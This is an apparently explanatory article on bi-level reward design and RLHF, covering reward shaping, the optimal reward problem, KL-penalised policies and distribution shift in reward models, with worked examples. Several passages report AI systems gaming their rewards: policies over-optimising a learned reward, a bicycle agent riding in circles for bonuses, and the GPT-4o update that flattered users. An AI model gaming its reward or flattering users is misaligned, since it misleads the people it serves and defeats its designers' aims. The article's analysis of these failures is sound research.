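# Bi-level reward design: choosing a reward by the policy it produces, and what this means for RLHF

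## What is a bi-level reward design problem?

Bi-level reward design is a form of reinforcement learning in which choosing the reward is part of the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone fixes the reward, a numerical score for behaviour, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In the bi-level version, an upper level adjusts the reward, a lower level trains an agent on it, and the designer judges the reward by how the trained agent behaves. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list applications including reward shaping (changing a reward to help an agent learn a task), the design of incentives and contracts, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fine-tuning large language models.

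### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the room's temperature. The *action* is what the agent chooses to do, here turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, for example 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Turning the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F is one policy, and flipping a coin to choose between on and off is another.

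Actions have delayed effects, since a heater that comes on now warms the room later. The agent therefore aims at the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If s and a stand for the state and action at each step, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The thermostat begins with more or less random switching, and over many trials it shifts towards whatever has brought a higher return.

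A language model fits the same scheme in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the model is the policy, and the whole answer counts as a single action, even though the model produces it one word-fragment at a time. The model receives one reward for the complete answer. Lambert points out that the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the answer, so there are no future rewards to discount and the return is just the reward. (Long conversations and tasks with many tool calls need the multi-step version.) A more important difference here, which Lambert also notes, is that textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, like the physics of the room, while in RLHF the reward is a learned model that the people training the system can change.

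### The two levels

Suppose then that the reward has adjustable parameters x. For the thermostat, x might hold the width of the comfortable band and a charge for each minute of heating. For a language model, x might be the millions or billions of weights inside the network that scores answers. Write r_x for the reward that these parameters produce. The bi-level problem is:

- Upper level: choose x to maximise F(x, π*(x)).
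- Lower level: π*(x) is the policy π that maximises the expected return under r_x.

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, give essentially this definition, but write the upper level as an objective to minimise. The upper objective F represents what the designer cares about, and the induced policy π*(x) is the policy that training on r_x produces. F can depend on x directly, for instance through a term that discourages extreme reward parameters. More importantly, F depends on x through π*(x), because changing the reward can change the policy that training produces, and the value of F can change with it. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, explain that the problem is called bi-level because one optimisation is nested inside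 the other. Their definition also lets x affect how states follow one another, which reward design does not need.

The designer controls only x, which determines the reward, and cannot set the policy's actions directly. The learning agent controls π. It observes states and rewards, but Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues note that it may never observe x, and its training does not use F. Because the designer has to anticipate the agent's response and the agent only responds, this literature often calls them the leader and the follower, terms borrowed from game theory.

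The lower level may have several optimal policies. Under the simple thermostat reward, a policy that holds the room at 68°F and one that holds it at 72°F both collect the full reward, but a householder who pays for the gas would prefer the cooler one. If F takes different values at the two policies, F(x, π*(x)) has no definite value until we specify which policy π*(x) denotes. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues choose the optimal policy with the most entropy, roughly the one that spreads its choices most evenly among equally good actions. They prove that only one such policy exists if every state has some chance of being the starting point and every policy keeps the system moving among all the states. Another remedy is to change the lower-level objective slightly by subtracting a suitable regularisation term (a strongly convex function of the policy's action probabilities) from the reward. Shen and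 colleagues show that this leaves exactly one optimal policy for each x. The KL penalty in RLHF, described below, has this effect.

### Why a sensible reward can induce a bad policy

The upper level is needed because a reward that looks reasonable can lead to unreasonable behaviour. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for reaching its destination quickly. This reward ranks ordinary trips well enough, since a direct route scores higher than a detour. But training pushes the car towards the highest-scoring behaviour, which is to speed and ignore safety. Checking the reward on familiar trips would not reveal this problem, because it only appears once an agent has trained on the reward.

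A reward learned from data has the same weakness. Lambert distinguishes this weakness, called reward over-optimisation, from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In reward over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, but true quality first rises and then falls because the reward only approximates quality. The policy typically ends up producing long, confident answers that score well but are unhelpful.

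OpenAI had a case of this kind on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Rewarding answers that users like seems reasonable, and OpenAI still described the signal as often useful. The ratings may not be the whole cause, since OpenAI refers to "changes" in the plural, but the episode shows that a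 plausible reward doesn't guarantee a good policy.

### Standard and iterative RLHF

Standard RLHF begins with a language model that developers have trained to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate example answers. They sample pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They fit a reward model to these choices, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Finally, they freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores from it. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

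Fitting a numerical reward to bare choices requires an assumption about how choices come from rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a picture of a noisy judge: the person perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula comes out exactly.

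The model also implies that preferences are never circular, but pooled data can violate this even when each person is consistent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues give the example of three people who rank three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the preference loss, the average over all recorded comparisons of

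−log σ( r_x(s, chosen answer) − r_x(s, rejected answer) )

where s is the prompt. If the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, that comparison contributes 0.31 to the average. If it puts the chosen answer behind by 1, the contribution is 1.31. Minimising the loss thus widens the gap where people agree, and narrows it where they often disagree.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the instruction-following model from the start of the process. For a given prompt the policy maximises

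Σ π(a)·r(a) − β · Σ π(a)·log( π(a)/π_ref(a) )

where both sums run over all possible answers a. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. It grows especially fast when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference model would almost never give, and those are also the answers on which the reward model is least trustworthy. The weight β sets the strength of the charge.

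Iterative RLHF repeats this sequence. Developers train the policy on the current reward, sample new outputs from the trained policy, collect human labels on them, refit the reward model, and then train again. Christiano and colleagues already worked this way in 2017, when they introduced RLHF to deep reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues describe that method as two processes, reward fitting and policy training, that run side by side and share a growing store of labelled pairs. Lambert counts five rounds for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and writes that by 2026 leading models go through many. Repeating the sequence brings the labelled outputs closer to what the policy now produces. Iterative RLHF is still not strictly a bi-level problem, because each refit treats the labelled outputs as fixed and does not account for how a different reward would have led to different outputs.

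### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one-step problems with a KL penalty, the lower level has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(a) = β·log( π*(a)/π_ref(a) ) + β·log Z

Now put this expression for r(a) into the penalised objective. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

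β·log Z − β · Σ π(a)·log( π(a)/π*(a) )

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. The unique best policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

In a simple example, answer A has reward 1, answer B has reward 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. The weights are 0.5 × 2.718 for A and 0.5 × 1 for B, so A gets a probability of 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, and B gets about 0.27. The penalised objective at this policy is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Always answering A would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. Staying at the reference model would score 0.5.

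A smaller β gives the reward more influence. At β = 0.1, the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time. The policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gave A a probability of only 0.1, then with β = 1 the best policy would raise this to about 0.23 and still answer B most of the time. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. For a real language model, nobody can compute Z, since it sums over every possible answer, and training only approximates π*. The formula is still useful because it shows how the ideal policy changes with the reward.

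A bi-level problem with only two responses, A and B, can be solved by hand. Suppose the reference model gives each response half the time, and the designer wants the trained model to give A 90% of the time. If x is A's reward minus B's, the induced policy gives A with probability σ(x/β). The designer therefore needs x = β·log 9, which is about 2.2 when β = 1 and grows in proportion to β.

### Reward learning and inverse reinforcement learning

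Ordinary reward learning can choose a different reward in the same example. If people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, the preference loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1, and a policy trained on that reward with β = 1 gives A 73% of the time. This reward fits the data perfectly, but it is wrong for a designer who wants A 90% of the time. A gap of 2.2 would produce that policy, though it fits the comparisons worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that developers fit the reward to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

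Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from somebody's behaviour, is closer to bi-level reward design. Zeng, Viano and colleagues write it with the same two levels. The lower level finds the best policy for a reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward until that policy makes an expert's recorded answers as probable as possible. Formally, this is the bi-level problem with a particular choice of F. If an expert answers A 90% of the time, inverse reinforcement learning with β = 1 also arrives at a gap of 2.2, but there the number is an estimate of what the expert values, and it can be wrong. In reward design, the 2.2 is a setting, judged only by the policy it produces.

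## Why reward an agent for something other than the goal?

In many reinforcement learning problems, the designer can write down the goal as a reward. A delivery robot, for example, can get 1 for each parcel it delivers and 0 otherwise. But a different reward can produce an agent that achieves that goal better, even though training pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward. Real agents learn slowly, plan only a few steps ahead, or work from a wrong model of their surroundings, and a well-chosen reward can make up for some of these weaknesses.

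### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the question through evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal has to learn how to behave before it has any. It learns from more immediate signals, such as the pleasure of eating, which evolved because they led to behaviour that helped animals reproduce.

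To turn this into an optimisation problem, they take a particular learning agent, a set R of candidate rewards and a range of environments in which the agent might find itself. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole lifetime, which they write as a history h. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ]

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r in a randomly drawn environment.

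Fitness is the upper-level objective here, and the agent's learning is the lower level. The earlier definition of a bi-level problem assumed an exact optimum at the lower level, but here the agent learns only what it can in one lifetime, and its early mistakes count toward its fitness. A reward that leads to an excellent policy too late can therefore score lower than one that leads quickly to a decent policy.

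In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid that walls divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their places change from one lifetime to the next. The agent gains a point of fitness each time it eats and nothing for drinking. But it cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For each reward, they picked the best learning rate and amount of random exploration from a coarse set of values, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences between rewards.

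Many of these rewards beat the best reward that depended on eating alone. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered the reward by 0.04 even though it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the eating-only rewards penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a lot, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent was seldom thirsty and ate too little.

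The second experiment put the food inside two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step, or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so no behaviour could earn fitness until then. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than the agent's usual hungry state. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty and could eat as soon as food appeared. With a reward for eating alone, the agent did not begin to learn that boxes could provide food until after step 10,000.

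A later paper has a more extreme case. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird sees a worm only when standing on it. The bird plans with a model that ignores the past, so it cannot take into account which corridors it has just checked. Its average catch over 10,000 steps depended strongly on the reward:

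| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a large bonus for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

With the eating-only reward, the bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. The bonus made it search the corridors systematically, although its model was as wrong as before. The researchers built these tiny worlds to show the effect, so we can infer little from the numbers about how large the gain would be elsewhere. But the experiments do establish that the true goal can be a very bad training reward.

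### Rewards for limited agents

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, argued that the gains from rewarding something other than the goal always come from some limit on the agent. If a designer could build any agent, the best agent using the designer's own reward would already behave as well as possible, so no other reward could improve on it. Real designers choose among agents with limited time, memory and computing power, and for these agents a different reward may help.

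To test this, Sorg varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. This time the bird could see the worm, which was at most eight planning steps away. A bird that does no planning moves at random whatever its reward, so reward design cannot help it. A bird that plans eight or more steps ahead does best with the true reward. Between these extremes, the bonus for neglected actions helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have.

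A short lifetime is another limit. In one of Sorg's environments, the designer values eating a fish at 1 and eating a worm at 0.04, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. With a lifetime of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time to benefit from it. The best reward in this range punishes eating fish, even though the designer values it most. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward encourages fishing and punishes eating worms. An agent with the designer's own preferences needs a lifetime of about 40,000 steps to do better by fishing.

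A reward can also steer an agent away from situations it misunderstands. Sorg placed a dark room in the middle of a grid and gave the agent a sensor that could not tell the room's two squares apart. With the true reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Adding a penalty for places where the model's predictions often failed, along with a small bonus for exploring, made the agent walk around the room. It then ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. An agent that avoids the room and otherwise acts optimally eats 0.0903.

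### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards is risky, since the agent may pursue them at the expense of the goal. Sorg recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They gave the agent a small bonus for riding toward the destination but no matching penalty for riding away from it, so the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly.

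Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that this extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

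To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting the later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms with Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over T steps, the same cancellation leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task ends, the first term is 0 because the designer sets Φ to 0 in the final state. If the task goes on forever, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

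Under this rule, the bicycle agent could not have gained by riding in circles, because it would have lost on the way back the reward it earned on the way out. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation of the reward, apart from changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 shows what shaping can do. The agent starts at 0 and can step left or right, though stepping left from 0 leaves it there. Reaching position 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). If the agent looks only one step ahead, it sees the reward from position 2 and steps right, but at 0 and 1 both directions appear to be worth nothing.

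Now add shaping with Φ(s) = s/3 at positions 0, 1 and 2, and Φ = 0 at the end.

| Step | True reward | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 0, or 2 to 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

With shaping, each step right earns 1/3 and each step back loses 1/3, so the short-sighted agent walks straight to the goal in three steps. Without shaping, it would flip a coin whenever both directions looked equal and need seven steps on average. If the goal were at position 100, the agent would need 100 steps with shaping and an average of about 9,900 without. An agent that can plan all the way to the goal collects the full reward of 1 either way, so shaping doesn't help it.

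Preserving the optimal policy is less useful when the agent cannot find that policy. Singh and colleagues point out that the bird with the faulty memory needs a permanent change in its behaviour, which a potential cannot provide. Common learning methods such as Q-learning estimate the long-run value of each action. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for these methods, adding a potential is equivalent to starting with different estimates. Further learning eventually overwrites those starting estimates.

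Sorg adds that a potential cannot favour one of two routes with the same start, end, length and true reward. A more general reward can favour the route on which a planner makes fewer mistakes.

### When a different reward cannot help

As the corridor illustrates, if the designer can give the learner the true reward and the learner optimises it exactly, no other reward can do better. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and let π° be a policy that maximises it. Whatever reward the upper level chooses, the induced policy has a true return of at most J(π°), which a learner that exactly optimises the true reward already achieves.

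The upper level is therefore useful when the learner is limited, like the agents above, or when the designer cannot give the learner the true objective. In RLHF, for instance, the designer cares about people's judgements of the model's answers, but nobody has a formula for those judgements that could serve as the reward.

Some bi-level formulations of shaping leave out the first situation. Zeng and colleagues write the shaped reward as the true reward r plus an adjustable extra reward. The lower level finds an exactly optimal policy for the sum, and the upper level adjusts the extra reward to maximise the policy's true return. Their motivation is that sparse or delayed rewards make policies hard to optimise. But with an exact lower level, an extra reward of zero already gives the highest possible true return. In the corridor, the shaped and unshaped rewards are therefore equally good under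 this formulation, although the short-sighted agent reaches the goal much faster with shaping.

A formulation can capture the speed of learning only if it includes the learner's limits. The optimal reward problem includes them by scoring the agent's whole lifetime. Another option is to score the policy after a fixed amount of training. An algorithm derived from the exact formulation may still speed up learning in practice, but the formulation gives no reason to expect it.

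### Learning the reward

The early experiments found good rewards by brute force, simulating many lifetimes for each of thousands of candidates. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, a more efficient search that repeatedly varies and selects small computer programs, in this case programs that calculate a reward. This found a better reward for the food-and-water world than brute force had, and adding irrelevant variables slowed it only a little. The search still had to evaluate every candidate over separate lifetimes.

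*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed how an agent could improve its reward function within a single lifetime. The agent uses a model of its environment to plan a few steps ahead and score each available action. It then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher scores. Because the scores come from a known calculation, the algorithm can work out how a small change in each reward parameter would affect the probability of the chosen action. If true reward follows soon after an action, the algorithm changes the parameters to make that action more likely. The paper also proved that, under certain conditions, the parameters converge, typically to values that no small change would improve.

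In the worm-hunting environment, birds that planned too few steps ahead ate more when the algorithm adjusted their reward. Birds that could plan far enough gained nothing from the adjustment, as the general argument predicts. Sorg and colleagues then gave the birds a model that left out the walls between corridors. When the reward had a separate adjustable number for each combination of observation and action, the birds still eventually did as well as possible, but learning took more than ten times as long.

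They also proved that a reward this flexible can make the planner follow any policy, however wrong its model is. At that extreme, the reward no longer describes a goal but indirectly specifies a policy. Such a reward also needs too many parameters for a large problem.

Later methods start from a hint, an extra reward that the designer thinks will help but may have got wrong. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), Hu and colleagues give the agent

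r(s, a) + z(s, a)·f(s, a)

where r is the true reward, f is the hint and z is a learned weight. The upper level adjusts z to raise the true return, while the lower level trains the policy on the combined reward. A weight of 0 ignores the hint and a negative weight reverses it. The weight can vary with the state and action, so the method can rely on a hint in some places and ignore it in others.

Suppose someone mistakenly sets the hint to 1/3 for moving left and −1/3 for moving right. With a weight of 1, the short-sighted agent at position 0 pushes against the wall forever, but a weight of −1 reverses the hint and leads the agent to the goal. Hu and colleagues also formally define the lower-level policy as one that maximises the combined reward, so a weight of 0 everywhere would again be a solution. Any benefit has to come during training, when the weights influence a policy that is still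 learning.

A learned weight cannot add anything where the hint is zero. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), Gupta and colleagues allow more general combinations, for example

g(s, a) + b·r(s, a) + c·f(s, a)

where the upper level learns the function g as well as the numbers b and c. The function g can supply rewards that neither the true reward nor the hint contains. Their motivation is that simply adding a hint to the true reward can produce behaviour that conflicts with the true reward.

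This can be a problem even for shaping that preserves the optimal policy. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially harms performance. The corridor shows how this can happen. With Φ(s) = (3 − s)/6, each of the first two steps right gives a reward of −1/6, and the last gives 5/6. An agent that plans to the end still goes to the goal, since the total reward is 1/2 and staying put gives 0. The short-sighted agent never leaves position 0.

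Other successors use a second learning agent for the upper level. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) presents ROSA, in which the second agent builds the extra reward from scratch, so the designer need not supply a hint. To save computation, the second agent adds rewards only in the states where they matter. The 2026 survey describes a similar arrangement, where a reward agent observes the first agent's behaviour and supplies frequent extra rewards. The reward agent also learns by reinforcement learning, and it aims to raise the first agent's true return.

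In all these methods, improving the reward takes computation that could have gone into training the policy or planning further ahead. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) therefore distinguish two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that a limited agent can do better with some other reward than with the true one. *Strong mitigation* means that the agent still does better when the computation used to find that reward is counted. They cite an earlier study by Bratman and colleagues, who compared agents with the same short computing time for each decision. An agent that split this time between improving its reward and planning beat one that used it all for planning. Liu and colleagues found the same benefit for teams of two cooperating agents in two simple environments.

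## How is RLHF written as a bi-level problem?

The bi-level version of RLHF scores a reward by how well it predicts people's choices between pairs of outputs. The pairs come from the policy trained on that reward, so each level depends on the other.

### The loop from 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used iterative RLHF to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true reward. People compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and the algorithm kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. A comparison typically took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human labels took 30 minutes to five hours of people's time. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting labels throughout training improved performance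 and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

In this loop, changing the reward changes the policy. The new policy produces different clips, people label them, and their labels change the next reward. But each refit of the reward treats the stored comparisons as fixed.

### The PARL formulation

PARL, the framework that Chakraborty and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, writes the whole loop as one optimisation problem. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy. For a language model, it is a prompt and an answer. Let R_x(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory when the reward parameters are x. A person compares two trajectories, and the label y is 1 if they prefer τ₀ and 0 if they prefer τ₁. The Bradley-Terry model gives

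P_x(τ₀ over τ₁) = σ( R_x(τ₀) − R_x(τ₁) )

The two levels are then:

- Upper level: choose x to maximise E[ y·log P_x(τ₀ over τ₁) + (1 − y)·log P_x(τ₁ over τ₀) ], where the induced policy π*(x) produces both trajectories and a person supplies y.
- Lower level: π*(x) is the policy that maximises the expected return under r_x.

The expression in square brackets is the log-probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. Its average over a fixed dataset is the preference loss with the sign reversed, so maximizing it would be ordinary reward-model fitting. In PARL, the pairs come from the policy trained on the reward model, so the parameters x affect the upper objective through both the predictions and the pairs to be predicted.

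RLHF is a special case of a more general upper objective:

G(x) = E[ U_x(τ) ] + Z(x)

Here U_x scores the trajectories of the induced policy, and Z is a regularisation term that depends only on the reward parameters. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a designer chooses which cell of a maze a robot should head for. The robot learns to reach that cell, and U_x measures how much reward it collects. Moving the goal away from the far corner costs the designer money, and Z subtracts that cost. In another example, the designer chooses where to put a workbench, a robot arm learns to carry parts there, and U_x measures the energy the arm uses. Z is zero in this example and in RLHF, where U_x scores a labelled pair of trajectories by the log-probability of the person's choice.

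### A reward model that is right only about old answers

The formulation is meant to address *distribution shift*, which occurs when someone fits a model to one kind of data and then uses it on another. In RLHF, the reward model learns from the old policy's answers, but during policy training it has to score the new policy's answers.

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question. Answer A has one paragraph, B has two and C has ten. Their true values to people are 0, 1 and −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people then prefer B to A in 73% of comparisons, A to C in 73%, and B to C in 88%. The reward model is crude and gives x points for each paragraph.

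Before RLHF, the language model gives A and B equally often and C once in a thousand answers. If people label 200 pairs of its answers, the chance that C never appears is about two in three. In that case the best fit is x = 1, which matches people's choices between A and B exactly. But with x = 1, the reward model also gives C a score of 10 and predicts that people would almost always choose it over B.

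We now train the policy on this reward with a KL penalty of weight β = 1. As derived earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward) and rescales. The factor for C is about 22,000, so the new policy gives C 81% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. The reward model was accurate on the old answers, but its reward for C, now the most common answer, is badly wrong.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on old answers. When a reward model cannot match people's preferences on every answer, training it on these labels favors accuracy on old answers over accuracy on others.

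How much harm the shift does in practice depends on the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the reward stayed about 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy did not find a kind of answer that the reward overrated. This check is harder when people's preferences are the only standard, because someone has to label the new answers.

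### Collecting fresh labels

One remedy is to label the new policy's answers and refit the reward model, as in iterative RLHF. In the example, people dislike C, which now appears in nearly all comparisons between different answers. If developers use only the new labels, the best fit is x = −0.2, which favours short answers. The policy trained on this reward gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, although people prefer B.

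C has now almost disappeared again, so the next set of labels would mostly compare A with B. The best fit would then return to x = 1, and C would come back. Each refit corrects the previous mistake without accounting for how the policy will respond to the correction. Keeping old labels, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes these swings smaller, as does changing the reward only a little each time.

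Suppose that developers repeatedly collect fresh labels, move x slightly towards a better fit and retrain the policy. This process settles at x = 0.23, where the comparisons between A and B push x up as much as the comparisons involving C push it down.

Labelling new answers takes time and money, so some methods try to correct the reward model without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons. A comparison between answers a and b receives the weight

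π_new(a)·π_new(b) / [ π_old(a)·π_old(b) ]

so pairs that the new policy produces more often count for more. After the first round of training in the example, a comparison between B and C would get a weight of about 220, and one between A and B a weight of about 0.03. The method cannot help if the old data contain no C at all, and a few comparisons with huge weights make the fit unreliable. It would also be too expensive to refit the reward model after every policy update, so Ackermann and colleagues do it at intervals. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, their method beat standard RLHF, though they note that the correction does not guarantee the best policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's current answers during training. It sped up learning in the experiments.

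### Differentiating through the choice of pairs

Fresh labels and reweighting both change the data to which developers fit the reward. PARL also includes the effect of the reward on the data. Write ℓ_x for the log-probability of a person's choice and ρ_x for the probability that the induced policy produces the pair. The derivative of the upper objective then has two terms:

∇G(x) = E[ ∇ℓ_x ] + E[ ℓ_x · ∇log ρ_x ]

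The first, the fitting term, changes x to predict people's choices better, with the pairs held fixed. The second, the sampling term, changes x so that the policy produces more of the pairs on which the reward model predicts those choices well, with the predictions held fixed.

The sampling term follows from the product rule. The expectation is a sum over pairs of ρ_x·ℓ_x, and both factors depend on x. The derivative of ρ_x equals ρ_x·∇log ρ_x, so the term containing it is again an average over pairs that the policy can sample. How people label a given pair does not depend on x, and neither do the environment's transition probabilities, so ∇log ρ_x is the sum of the derivatives of log π*(x) over all the actions in the two trajectories.

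These derivatives are hard to calculate because they describe how a fully trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly. The exact formula involves second derivatives of the lower-level objective.

Ordinary RLHF training drops the sampling term. Standard RLHF also calculates the fitting term only on pairs from the original model. The 2017 loop collected pairs from the changing policy, and left out the data's dependence on the policy only when calculating how to change the reward. Chakraborty and colleagues write that the existing procedure completely ignores this dependence, which is too strong for the 2017 loop.

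The sampling term matters more in some problems than in others. In the workbench example, the energy the arm uses depends on the workbench's position only through the arm's behaviour, so the fitting term is zero and the sampling term is the whole derivative. A designer who dropped the sampling term would compute a derivative of zero and couldn't tell from it which way to move the workbench.

In the example with three answers, following the full derivative leads to x = 0.17, slightly below the 0.23 reached by taking small steps with fresh labels. A lower x makes C rarer, and the reward model predicts comparisons involving C least accurately. The table shows the policy that results from each way of choosing x, with β = 1 throughout. Average quality is the expected true value of an answer.

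| How developers choose x | x | A | B | C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| One fit to old answers | 1 | 5% | 14% | 81% | −0.68 |
| One refit to new answers only | −0.2 | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% | 0.45 |
| Small steps with fresh labels | 0.23 | 44% | 55% | 0.7% | 0.55 |
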